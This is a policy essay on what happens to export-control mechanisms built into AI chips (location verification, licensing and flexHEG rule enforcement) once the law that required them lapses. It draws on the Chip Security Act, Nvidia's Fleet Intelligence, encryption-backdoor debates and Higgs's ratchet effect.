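# When the law behind a chip control ends but the control stays in the hardware

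## How a control can remain in a chip after its law has ended

AI accelerators are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export, and researchers and legislators have proposed backing such restrictions with controls inside the chips. These controls would report where a chip is, measure what it computes, or stop it from working without permission. The legal basis for a control can be a statute, a regulation, a licence condition or a treaty. Any of those can end, but the circuits, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and cryptographic keys that make up the control stay in place.

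Suppose a statute requires every AI chip sold abroad to answer location checks from its manufacturer's servers, and to stop computing if ninety days pass without a new licence, a small file that the manufacturer signs and the customer loads. The statute has an expiry date, and the legislature does not renew it, so the government can no longer require the manufacturer to run the scheme. The chips in the customer's data centre still hold the same keys and run the same firmware, and their ninety-day counters keep running. If the manufacturer now closes its licensing office, all of those chips will stop computing within ninety days, even though no law requires them to.

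The legal authority to require or use the control ended at midnight. A lapse ends only that authority. The control may continue to operate, because the manufacturer can keep sending location checks the next day, out of habit or for its own purposes. Even if the manufacturer stops, the technical capability remains, meaning what the hardware, firmware and keys can do, whether or not anyone has the right to use them that way. The control is then dormant, which means it is installed and workable but unused. Only disablement ends the capability, by changing the device or its keys so that the control can no longer act. A final firmware version that leaves the function out would do this.

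A control can also begin operating before any law requires it. In November 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, a program that verifies the identity and location of its processors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors. No statute required this. The Chip Security Act, a bill to make companies track exported AI chips, had not yet passed when Eastland reported on it that same week in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If Congress passed the bill and later repealed it, Nvidia could in principle keep requiring the checks as a condition of sale.

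### How a chip checks whom to obey

These controls depend on digital signatures. A signing key is a secret number that its holder can use to compute a signature for any file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that signature but cannot forge one. Changing a single bit of the file makes verification fail. A chip that checks signatures this way accepts only firmware, rules and licences signed with the secret key, so even the chip's owner cannot install their own without it.

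The manufacturer first writes a public key, in the factory, into memory that nobody can later modify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for licences, where a chip permanently stores the licence provider's public key so that it can distinguish authentic licences from counterfeits.

Each time the chip powers up, it performs a secure boot, in which a small built-in program reads the firmware, checks its signature against the stored public key, and starts it only if the check succeeds. An owner could write a working version without the location function but could not sign it, so the chip would not run it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, contrast this with ordinary software, which a user can easily modify or replace. They also describe the most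 common way around secure boot. An attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which makes the check wrongly pass on a chip that isn't protected against this attack. Someone without the signing key can therefore change the firmware on an unprotected chip, but needs physical access and some skill.

Updates go through the same check. The manufacturer signs a new version, the operator loads it, and the chip installs it if the signature is valid. The check doesn't limit the new version to the purpose of the old one. An update can fix a bug or tighten a rule, and in the design that Petrie and Aarne propose, it can also change who must approve the next update. Key holders who can still sign such updates after the legal authority has lapsed have residual update power.

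A plain digital signature does not expire. Suppose the ninety-day requirement arrived with firmware version 7. An owner who still has a copy of version 6 could install it to avoid the requirement, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in the chip's secure memory and refusing firmware with a lower number. This is useful because old versions may contain security holes that newer ones have fixed. After the law lapses, however, it also prevents the owner from returning the chip to its condition before the law. To remove the requirement, someone with the signing key has to produce a version 8 without it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for licences, which carry increasing serial numbers so that a chip can reject an old one.

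The last mechanism, attestation, lets a chip report its state to outsiders. The chip generates a key pair, keeps the private key inside, and uses it to sign measurements such as which firmware it has loaded. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signed measurements came from that device. A regulator might use attestation to check that a control is running, and after the law lapses, a buyer could use it to check that the control has been removed.

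None of these steps takes the state of the law as an input. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a function that authorizes an update by returning true or false based on the firmware file, its signatures, the list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required. Repealing a statute changes none of those inputs. Engineers could add an expiry date, and a chip with a secure clock could act on it, but the date would be a guess, made at signing, about when the law would end. It would stay the same if the legislature renewed the statute or a court struck it down early. The law can affect the chip only through the people who hold the keys, by ordering them to sign, forbidding them to sign, or punishing them afterwards. Much of the argument about lapsed controls is over how reliable that connection is.

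### A proposal for rules that can change after sale

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious control, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would add two main parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world and checks the data and instructions that pass through against rules, such as a limit on the computation used in one training run. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and protects them against tampering; in its strongest form, an attempt to open it wipes the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator. The rules are part of the firmware, so the parties whose signatures the device requires can replace them after sale. If a treaty that relied on flexHEGs ended, the chips would therefore still have a general means of enforcing rules,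 including rules the treaty never contained. FlexHEGs have not been deployed, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still calls them "a proposed technology". The 2024 paper mentions work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which its builders did not intend to meet every security requirement. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work.

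### How authority ends, and how use can resume

Legal authority can lapse in several ways, which differ in who acts and how much warning everyone gets.

- Expiry: a date in the text arrives. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland.
- Repeal: a legislature cancels its own statute, as the British Parliament did in 2010 with the Identity Cards Act.
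- Rescission: an executive withdraws its own order or regulation. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, under which developers had to report AI training runs above 10^26 operations.
- Court annulment: judges declare a law invalid, as the Court of Justice of the European Union did in 2014 with the directive that made telecoms companies retain their customers' traffic data.
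- Treaty exit or expiry: a state withdraws, as the United States did in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or the treaty reaches the end of its term.

If a law has a fixed expiry date, the manufacturer has time to prepare a clean final update, but a court can strike a law down before anyone has prepared one. If a state leaves a treaty, the chips stay on its territory while other governments may still hold keys to them.

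Reactivation is the renewed use of a dormant control. It can follow new authorization, for example if the legislature passes a new statute a year after the old one expired and the manufacturer restarts its location servers. It can also happen under a different law, for example if a prosecutor in a smuggling case uses general powers of criminal procedure to obtain an order that makes the manufacturer locate one customer's chips. Finally, it can happen without any authorization, if an intruder steals the signing key or an employee misuses it. Reasonable people are likely to disagree about the prosecutor's order, though few would call the new statute an abuse and hardly anyone would defend the theft. Disablement, if it works, prevents all of these uses, including the legitimate ones.

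### Controls that report and controls that restrict

How much a lapse matters depends on what the control can do. Some controls only report information. In location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be, and several servers together can narrow down the region. Other reporting controls produce signed measurements of how much computation a chip has done. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes another reporting control, Fleet Intelligence, in which an open-source program on the customer's servers collects operating data in read-only form and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, with cryptographic attestation on the two newest chip generations.

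Other controls can restrict a chip or stop it. Geolocking prevents a chip from working in prohibited places. Under offline licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator loads another licence. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

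After the law lapses, a reporting control threatens the owner's privacy, because somebody may still learn where the chips are and perhaps how hard they are working. If nobody requests reports, the chips keep working as before. A restricting control can harm the owner if somebody uses it without authority, or if nobody renews the licences and the chips stop automatically. The second danger is easy to overlook because in most fields a control that nobody maintains is harmless. When licences expire, the owner still needs the key holder after the law has ended, at least to sign a final release from the requirement. Disconnecting the chips from the internet doesn't remove this need, since Petrie and Aarne's scheme counts time or use on the device itself and accepts licences through any channel.

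If a chip only has to attest to what it is doing, its owner can install updates voluntarily, because each attestation identifies the rules it covers. But if the chip has to comply with new rules, the owner could decline the update. Petrie and colleagues therefore make the chip depend on periodic licences, each of which can specify a minimum firmware version. They give three months as an example of the interval. As one protection against abuse, they suggest a permanently approved "baseline ruleset" to which any chip could revert. This would spare the owner a complete shutdown, although some restriction would remain.

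Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that would require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. A chip that could only report its location when sold might therefore acquire a restriction later through an ordinary signed update. The owner would have to install that update, which is a safeguard as long as the chip does not already need regular updates to keep running.

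### Where opinions divide

One view is that ending the law is enough, because officials may no longer use the control, companies no longer have to maintain it, and courts can deal with anyone who uses it anyway. A second view is that the control must also be disabled when its legal authority ends, because it would still work even if using it were prohibited. A third is that the control should be kept dormant but usable, so that a government or group of treaty partners facing a new danger would not have to wait years for another generation of chips.

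These views differ on four questions. Who holds the signing keys after the law lapses, and what can they still make the chip do? Does the authority really end, or does another law immediately permit the same use? Do dormant controls tend to come back into use? Is a switched-off control safe to leave in a working device, where an intruder may find it? Someone who trusts the key holders and the courts can accept a lapse with no change to the hardware, unless the switched-off control is unsafe, because an intruder doesn't need legal authority to use it.

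## The view that ending the legal authority is enough

On this view, repealing the law or letting it expire is enough to deal with the control, and nobody has to send new firmware to the chips or destroy any keys. The view is easier to find in how legislation is drafted than in published arguments. The Chip Security Act has detailed rules for bringing tracking mechanisms into use and none for taking them out of use. Its drafters may have assumed that the end of the law would be enough, or they may simply not have thought about it. Most of the case for the view is therefore a reconstruction, except for an argument about refusing verification, which comes from the researchers who propose flexHEGs.

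An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the Chip Security Act, a company that broke the tracking rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute on exports of sensitive commercial technology, and would face that statute's penalties. If Congress repealed the tracking rules, the Commerce Department could no longer use them to penalize a company that ignored a request for its customers' chip locations.

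Using the control without legal authority would often be unlawful. A company could ask a court to stop an official who kept demanding chip locations after the law was repealed, and someone who broke into the location servers would commit a crime under general computer misuse laws. These legal protections are limited, though, because someone has to notice the misuse first. A location check doesn't interrupt the chip's work, so an owner who never inspects the network traffic might not know it had happened.

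Undetected misuse is easier to tolerate when the control can only report information and can't stop the chips from working. But a leaked location could still matter a lot to a company that keeps its data centres secret.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish treaties that use flexHEGs only to verify what states are doing from treaties in which the devices enforce a shared set of rules. Under a verification-only treaty, they point out, the user can always refuse to verify. The device can produce a signed statement about its computations, but the user controls the building and the network cable and can keep the statement from leaving. If the user refuses while the treaty is in force, the other parties will suspect a violation and may respond. After the treaty ends, the user can refuse without violating any agreement. The same reasoning applies to a domestic law that requires location checks, because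 an owner can block the server's requests and the chip will keep computing.

Refusing works this well only if nothing else depends on the verification. An owner who refuses may lose the use of the chips if they need a licence that the issuer grants only after a successful check, or lose the supply of new ones if the manufacturer sells only to customers who report. Refusing also does nothing about information the owner has already handed over.

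### What the Chip Security Act would require

Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill with two colleagues in May 2025, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025). Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would have the Secretary of Commerce report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. Within that year, the Secretary would also have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination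 of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names.

The amendment lists three kinds of mechanism and lets the Secretary accept others that give similar confidence:

- Audits: periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's approved site.
- Attestations: periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. These are assurances from a company, unlike the signed measurements that a chip produces about itself.
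- Ping-based checks: location verification through a trusted "landmark" server, using secure software or firmware.

If Commerce chose audits or company attestations, repeal would be enough. Inspectors would stop visiting, companies would stop sending statements, and the chips would contain nothing to disable. Of the three methods, only ping-based checks leave a working function in the device.

Earlier drafts focused more narrowly on location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July of that year, extends the deadline from 180 days to a year and changes the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms to one that they be "secured by" them. The mechanisms still had to implement location verification. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The June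 2026 text calls for proof that nobody has diverted the chip, which a site visit can supply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, presents this flexibility as a strength, since the bill mandates no particular technology and on-site audits could cover offline data centres.

Commerce might still prefer ping-based checks. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that they were the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade, as Infobae reports. The weakness of audits is another reason to prefer pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming could move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection depends little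 on law.

Even a ping-based requirement might add little to the hardware. Before the bill existed, Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In its reply to industry critics, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips already send out temperature and power data, so adding location would take minimal technical change, and that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Foster that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and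 Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

If Foster is right, the chips would be about as trackable after repeal as they were before the law. A defender of the first view can fairly say that there would then be little to remove, and that a manufacturer that deleted the tracking function in one update could restore it in another. But it also follows that the statute didn't give the manufacturer this capability, so repeal wouldn't take it away.

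### Limits on what the mechanisms can do

The amendment's "rules of construction" limit how courts and officials may interpret it. They may not read it as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing is another word for geolocking), or location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. These clauses are the best textual support for the claim that a lapse of the Act would be harmless, because the mechanisms it asks for would only report information.

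The rules of construction are weaker than a ban, however. They don't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, but they don't forbid it either, and another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. In a second stage, within two years of enactment and then annually for three years, the Secretary would assess possible enhancements, including methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. The Secretary could then require any enhancements judged appropriate, up to two years after completing an assessment. A method of preventing unauthorized use might well be a restriction. A lawyer for the chip companies would argue that the rules of construction weigh against that reading, and could be right. Still, what the Act would leave in the chips depends on decisions that Commerce might make as late as seven years after enactment.

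The Secretary of Commerce could also verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, record each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers, shippers and others in the supply chain to supply the details. The amendment sets no date for deleting this record. After a repeal, Commerce would lose the power to demand new entries under the Act but would still have the old ones. Many data centres stay where they are for years, so the recorded locations could remain accurate long after the repeal.

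The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips that lack such mechanisms. Congress would get thirty days' notice and a quantitative justification. A waiver would suspend the duty without repealing the law, and the amendment does not limit how long a waiver lasts or address the mechanisms already in customers' chips. Those mechanisms could remain unused during the waiver, and Commerce could require their use again as soon as it ended.

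The amendment's tracking requirement has no end date, so it would continue until Congress repealed it, although the scheduled assessments of enhancements stop after a few years. After a repeal, nobody would have to remove or disable a mechanism. The amendment mentions disabling one only as tampering, which the final rule may require companies to report to Commerce. The AI Overwatch Act, by contrast, gives its main restriction a minimum term.

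The final law may not repeat these two omissions. Eastland reports that by 3 December 2026, House and Senate leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said the three chip bills in the package had undergone "minimal changes", and they expected the package to be released as soon as that week. Both chambers still had to pass it, though they have passed a defence bill in each of the last fifty years. Eastland describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June amendment. If the changes were minimal, the final text probably also lacks an end date and a duty of removal, but this is inferred from a description of the bill, and the actual wording could differ.

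### Nvidia's requirement rests on contracts

Nvidia first presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool for looking after large numbers of processors. Its May 2026 announcement of the service's general release lists power, temperature, performance, hardware faults and consistent configuration as things to monitor (NVIDIA, 2026). An operator can use the service to see which processors are idle or overheating.

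The tool can also indicate where a processor is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a method that combines operating data with measurements of network latency, the time messages take to travel. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which cites Reuters, the response time between a chip and Nvidia's servers made it possible to estimate which country the chip was in. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply takes ten milliseconds, the signal took at most five to reach the chip, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Congestion and detours lengthen the delay and make the chip seem farther away than it is.

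At first, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that it could only monitor processors, not disable them, in keeping with Nvidia's public opposition to kill switches. Jacobs reasonably doubted that the tool, as Nvidia then offered it, would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

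In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware notes that partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so Nvidia had given companies a commercial reason to enrol. Enrolment otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced the broader requirement. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI will have to use the tool to verify, for Commerce Department audits, which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar, it has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply. TecnoAndroid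 adds that it gave neither a starting date nor the exact method of checking location in an audit, so it is too early to tell how hard the requirement will be to avoid.

Suppose that Congress passes the Act, Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as a suitable mechanism, and a later Congress repeals the Act in 2030. Commerce can no longer demand reports under the Act. But a cloud company in Malaysia still has its agreement with Nvidia, and if that agreement requires Fleet Intelligence, the company has to keep it running until the agreement ends under its own terms or the two companies change it. The data collection also stays lawful in most circumstances, because the cloud company has agreed to it. The company can't rely on the argument that unauthorized use is unlawful, because Nvidia's use is authorized.

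The customer could still remove the program from its own servers, and the processors would go on computing. But if Nvidia responded by withdrawing partner status or delaying the next shipment, few cloud companies could keep refusing to run it for long. Nvidia might drop the requirement after a repeal, since it costs money to run and may annoy customers. Or it might keep the requirement as evidence that its chips are not reaching prohibited buyers, because ordinary export controls would still apply.

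The November announcement also weakens the argument that an agency without authority cannot compel a vendor. It came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees about whether the company's chips had reached China. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) describes the new measures as a response to growing scrutiny from lawmakers. Legislators got a tracking requirement without passing a statute. Commerce can also put pressure on Nvidia, because the company needs its permission for many sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. A company that depends on such licences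 has good reason to cooperate with requests it could legally refuse, and repealing the Chip Security Act wouldn't change that.

A defender of the first view could reply that this is ordinary commerce. The government's power over the customer has ended, leaving only a supplier's condition that the customer accepted and can try to renegotiate. That is reasonable if the concern is state power, but less convincing if the concern is who knows where the chips are, because the same data would keep going to the same servers and officials could still ask Nvidia to share it.

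### Foster's plan for licences

Before the Chip Security Act existed, Foster told Reuters he planned a bill with two parts, one to track chips and one to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under the export rules. The May 2025 bill required only the tracking. In a talk about the bill, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he said he wanted a licensing mechanism by which a smuggled chip "will cease operating", and explained that the bill provided only for a study of additional measures.

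Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce his separate licensing bill in 2027. Its prospects are better than they would have been a year earlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his party won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Foster says the Huang affair has increased support among his colleagues. He has not yet said publicly how long a licence would last or who would issue it.

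If the law ended, what happened to the chips would depend on how the licensing worked. If each chip received one licence for its whole life, most owners would hardly notice the change, although a chip that changed hands might need a new licence that nobody was obliged to issue. If owners had to renew their licences, their chips would work until the current ones ran out. If a chip had to consult a server every time it connected, it could fail on the day the issuer turned the server off, perhaps after a routine restart. A chip that had already lost its licence, rightly or by mistake, might never work again, because the office that could restore the licence would have closed.

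A chip with a location check keeps working if its owner refuses to cooperate, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops if the issuer refuses to provide one. After a repeal, Commerce could not use the licensing law to order Nvidia either to withhold licences or to issue them, so the limits on an agency's power that protect the owner of a tracked chip would work against the owner of a licensed one. An owner whose contract entitled it to licences could sue, but that would take months, during which an idle data centre would lose money every day. A court order would also be of little use if the issuer had gone out of business or destroyed its signing key.

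Ending the authority would be enough for Foster's chips only if the law also required someone to issue a final licence without an expiry date. A legislature that repealed the law could put that duty in the repealing act. If the law expired instead, there would be no repealing act, so the original law would have to include the duty.

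## The case for disabling the control and the case for keeping it in reserve

Some people want a control disabled as soon as its legal authority ends. They reason that a legislature can accept some risk of misuse to catch smugglers while the law is in force. After the law ends, nobody is entitled to use the control for that purpose, but an intruder or a dishonest employee may still be able to use it. Most published arguments on this side are about whether to build such controls at all, but they remain relevant after a law lapses because a dormant control has the same keys and code as an active one.

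### Objections to built-in access

*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the most detailed technical case. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts wrote it in response to James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then British prime minister, who both wanted police access to encrypted communications. Many of the fifteen had written a report in 1997 against similar plans, including the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device that let officials recover the keys. Most worked at universities and had no product to protect. But one worked at Microsoft and another at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and many were defending a position they had held publicly for almost twenty years.

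They described three general problems. Companies would have to give up forward secrecy, the practice of deleting decryption keys right after use so that a later theft doesn't expose past data. Systems would become more complex, and every new feature can interact with others to create security holes. Whoever kept the access keys would become a target, because a thief could use them to do everything the police could.

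Losing forward secrecy hardly matters for AI chips, since a location check or a licence doesn't decrypt anyone's messages. Complexity matters more, especially for functions that officials intend to use secretly, which Abelson and colleagues consider harder to test. The danger of stolen keys applies most directly, because a thief with a chip's signing key could issue commands that the chip would accept. Abelson and colleagues note that the Stuxnet and Duqu 2 malware relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. But a manufacturer needs a firmware signing key anyway, to fix bugs. Disabling the location function wouldn't remove that key, although a thief would then have to write the function again instead of just calling it.

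Abelson and colleagues take their best evidence from telephone networks, where the law already required access for wiretaps. The US National Security Agency found security problems in every switch with this kind of access that was submitted to it for testing. In Greece, unknown intruders used a built-in interception interface to wiretap senior officials. Abelson and colleagues also argue that the risk grows with the period that the access covers, so keeping a year of old data readable for the police puts that whole year of data at risk. By the same reasoning, a dormant control exposes the chip's owner for as long as it can still work, even if the law ended long ago.

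The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made similar arguments against the Chip Security Act in 2025. American agencies and allies would buy the same chips as everyone else, so an enemy who found a flaw in the location check might learn where sensitive government and military systems were. A flaw could also give an attacker a way to disable those systems. The Center went too far in saying that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, because the Senate bill only told two departments to study ways of modifying smuggled chips. But it also pointed out that if Congress updated the requirements, older chips could keep the old vulnerabilities, and that security teams already struggle to maintain products near the end of their lives. A repeal could create the same problem for every chip with the mechanism.

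The Center is a nonprofit policy group that works closely with technology companies and has long opposed encryption backdoors, which are hidden or special ways into a protected system. Its article also makes the chip makers' commercial argument that tracking could drive buyers to Chinese suppliers.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised the matter on behalf of those buyers. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It published no test of an H20. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and, as Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip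 Security Risks* (2025) reports, for supporting proof.

It is hard to prove to a buyer that a control has been disabled. Attestation can show which firmware a chip is running, but even after the American law is repealed, a suspicious buyer would have to trust that the firmware and circuits contain no hidden function and that Nvidia won't sign a different version next month.

The regulator also had industrial reasons to press the point. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing was urging local companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. China was also trying to make more of its own AI chips. A security scare helped with both, though the concern may still have been sincere.

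Nvidia responded within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its processors contain any of the three. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber called a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He had no objection to features such as a phone's remote wipe, because they are optional and the user controls them. This distinction is useful when a law lapses, because an owner can delete optional software on the day of the repeal but can't delete a control that is wired into the chip.

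Nvidia had an interest in saying this, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy others. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither the Chip Security Act nor location verification by timing requires a kill switch or a backdoor, so much of Reber's statement attacked something the bill didn't contain. Nvidia also later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, which is hard to reconcile with his defence of optional software.

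Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper Chip as a warning. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who later co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, showed that a user could forge the data field that officials needed to recover the key, and so keep the strong encryption while shutting the government out. The Center inaccurately describes his discovery as a flaw that allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore good evidence that such controls are hard to build well, but weaker evidence that they endanger their owners. The telephone switches are a better example of that danger.

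### Higgs's ratchet

The objections so far are mainly about intruders, but the economic historian Robert Higgs gave a reason to worry about governments too. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US government's powers grow suddenly in a war or a depression and shrink afterwards, but not to the level they would have reached without the crisis. He calls this a ratchet effect.

He gave two main reasons why the retreat is incomplete. Agencies, statutes and court precedents outlast the crisis that produced them. People also get used to the new powers, partly because the worst predictions about them don't come true and partly because some people now make a living from them. After 1945, officials quickly dismantled much of the system of wartime economic control, but government-funded factories and equipment remained, as did a much more effective income tax. Econlib also cites New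 York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

A power that has ended completely can also be easier to create the second time. In January 1942 President Roosevelt set up a National War Labor Board modeled on a First World War board that had closed in 1919. His officials did not have to invent the arrangement or persuade people that it was possible.

Higgs never claimed that every crisis has this effect. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland successfully resisted demands for federal unemployment relief because he thought it unconstitutional. Some economists reject the ratchet because government spending often returns to its earlier trend after a crisis. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that the important legacies are institutional and ideological, and don't appear in spending figures. That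 is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since an attitude can persist without leaving any record. Higgs also writes as an advocate of limited government, so he may notice the powers that remained more readily than those that disappeared.

### What a second use costs

Higgs wrote about institutions, but his argument has a version for hardware. Suppose that officials compare the costs and benefits of a control on a single scale. This is a simplification, because money, delay and political trouble don't convert neatly into one another. They will use the control for the first time if

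B > I + R + P

where B is the benefit they expect, I is the cost of installing the control, R is the cost of running it, and P is the political cost of deciding to use it. After a lapse, someone has already paid for the installation, and repealing the law doesn't refund the money. If the control is dormant, a second use therefore requires only

B > R + P

If running costs are small, almost the only thing left to pay is the political cost of the decision. If somebody has disabled the control, officials must also pay J, the cost of restoring it, so a second use requires

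B > J + R + P

Leaving the control dormant makes a difference when the benefit is large enough to justify running the control but too small to justify restoring it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Installing the control costs 100 points, running it costs 10, and the political damage counts as 40. Restoring a disabled control costs 60, less than the first installation because the design already exists. A few years after the law lapses, an emergency occurs in which officials think the control would be worth 70 points.

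| State of the control (all numbers invented) | Costs still to pay | Benefit needed | Used for a benefit of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never installed | 100 + 10 + 40 | 150 | No |
| Dormant | 10 + 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Disabled | 60 + 10 + 40 | 110 | No |
| Dormant, but the public remembers the first use with anger | 10 + 75 | 85 | No |

In the second row, officials use the control in an emergency that would never have justified building it. This is the hardware version of the ratchet, and it can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

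The last row shows how the argument can fail. The political cost can rise after the first use, and here an increase of more than 20 points is enough to prevent the second. If the first use went badly, for example because the control stopped a hospital's processors by mistake, opponents will have an example to cite and an organisation ready to publicise it. Something somewhat similar happened in the encryption debate. When officials revived the idea of built-in access in 2014 and 2015, many of the experts who had fought over it in the 1990s met again and reused much of their earlier analysis. But Clipper barely reached the market, so we can't infer from it whether public memory would restrain the use of a control already in millions of devices.

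Higgs's account of learning suggests that bringing a control back could also become politically easier. If the first use was uneventful, people may conclude that the critics exaggerated. Much probably depends on whether anyone noticed the control. Most of the public would have nothing to remember about a location check that ran quietly for five years, so the least visible controls may be politically the easiest to bring back.

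The cost of restoration, J, varies even more. Transformer reports research suggesting that the firmware update for location checks might cost less than a million dollars. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If these figures are right, restoring a location check would cost less than running it for a year, and disabling it would do little to discourage a determined government. The delay in restoring it might discourage the government more, though the institute thinks the system could be in place in as little as six months.

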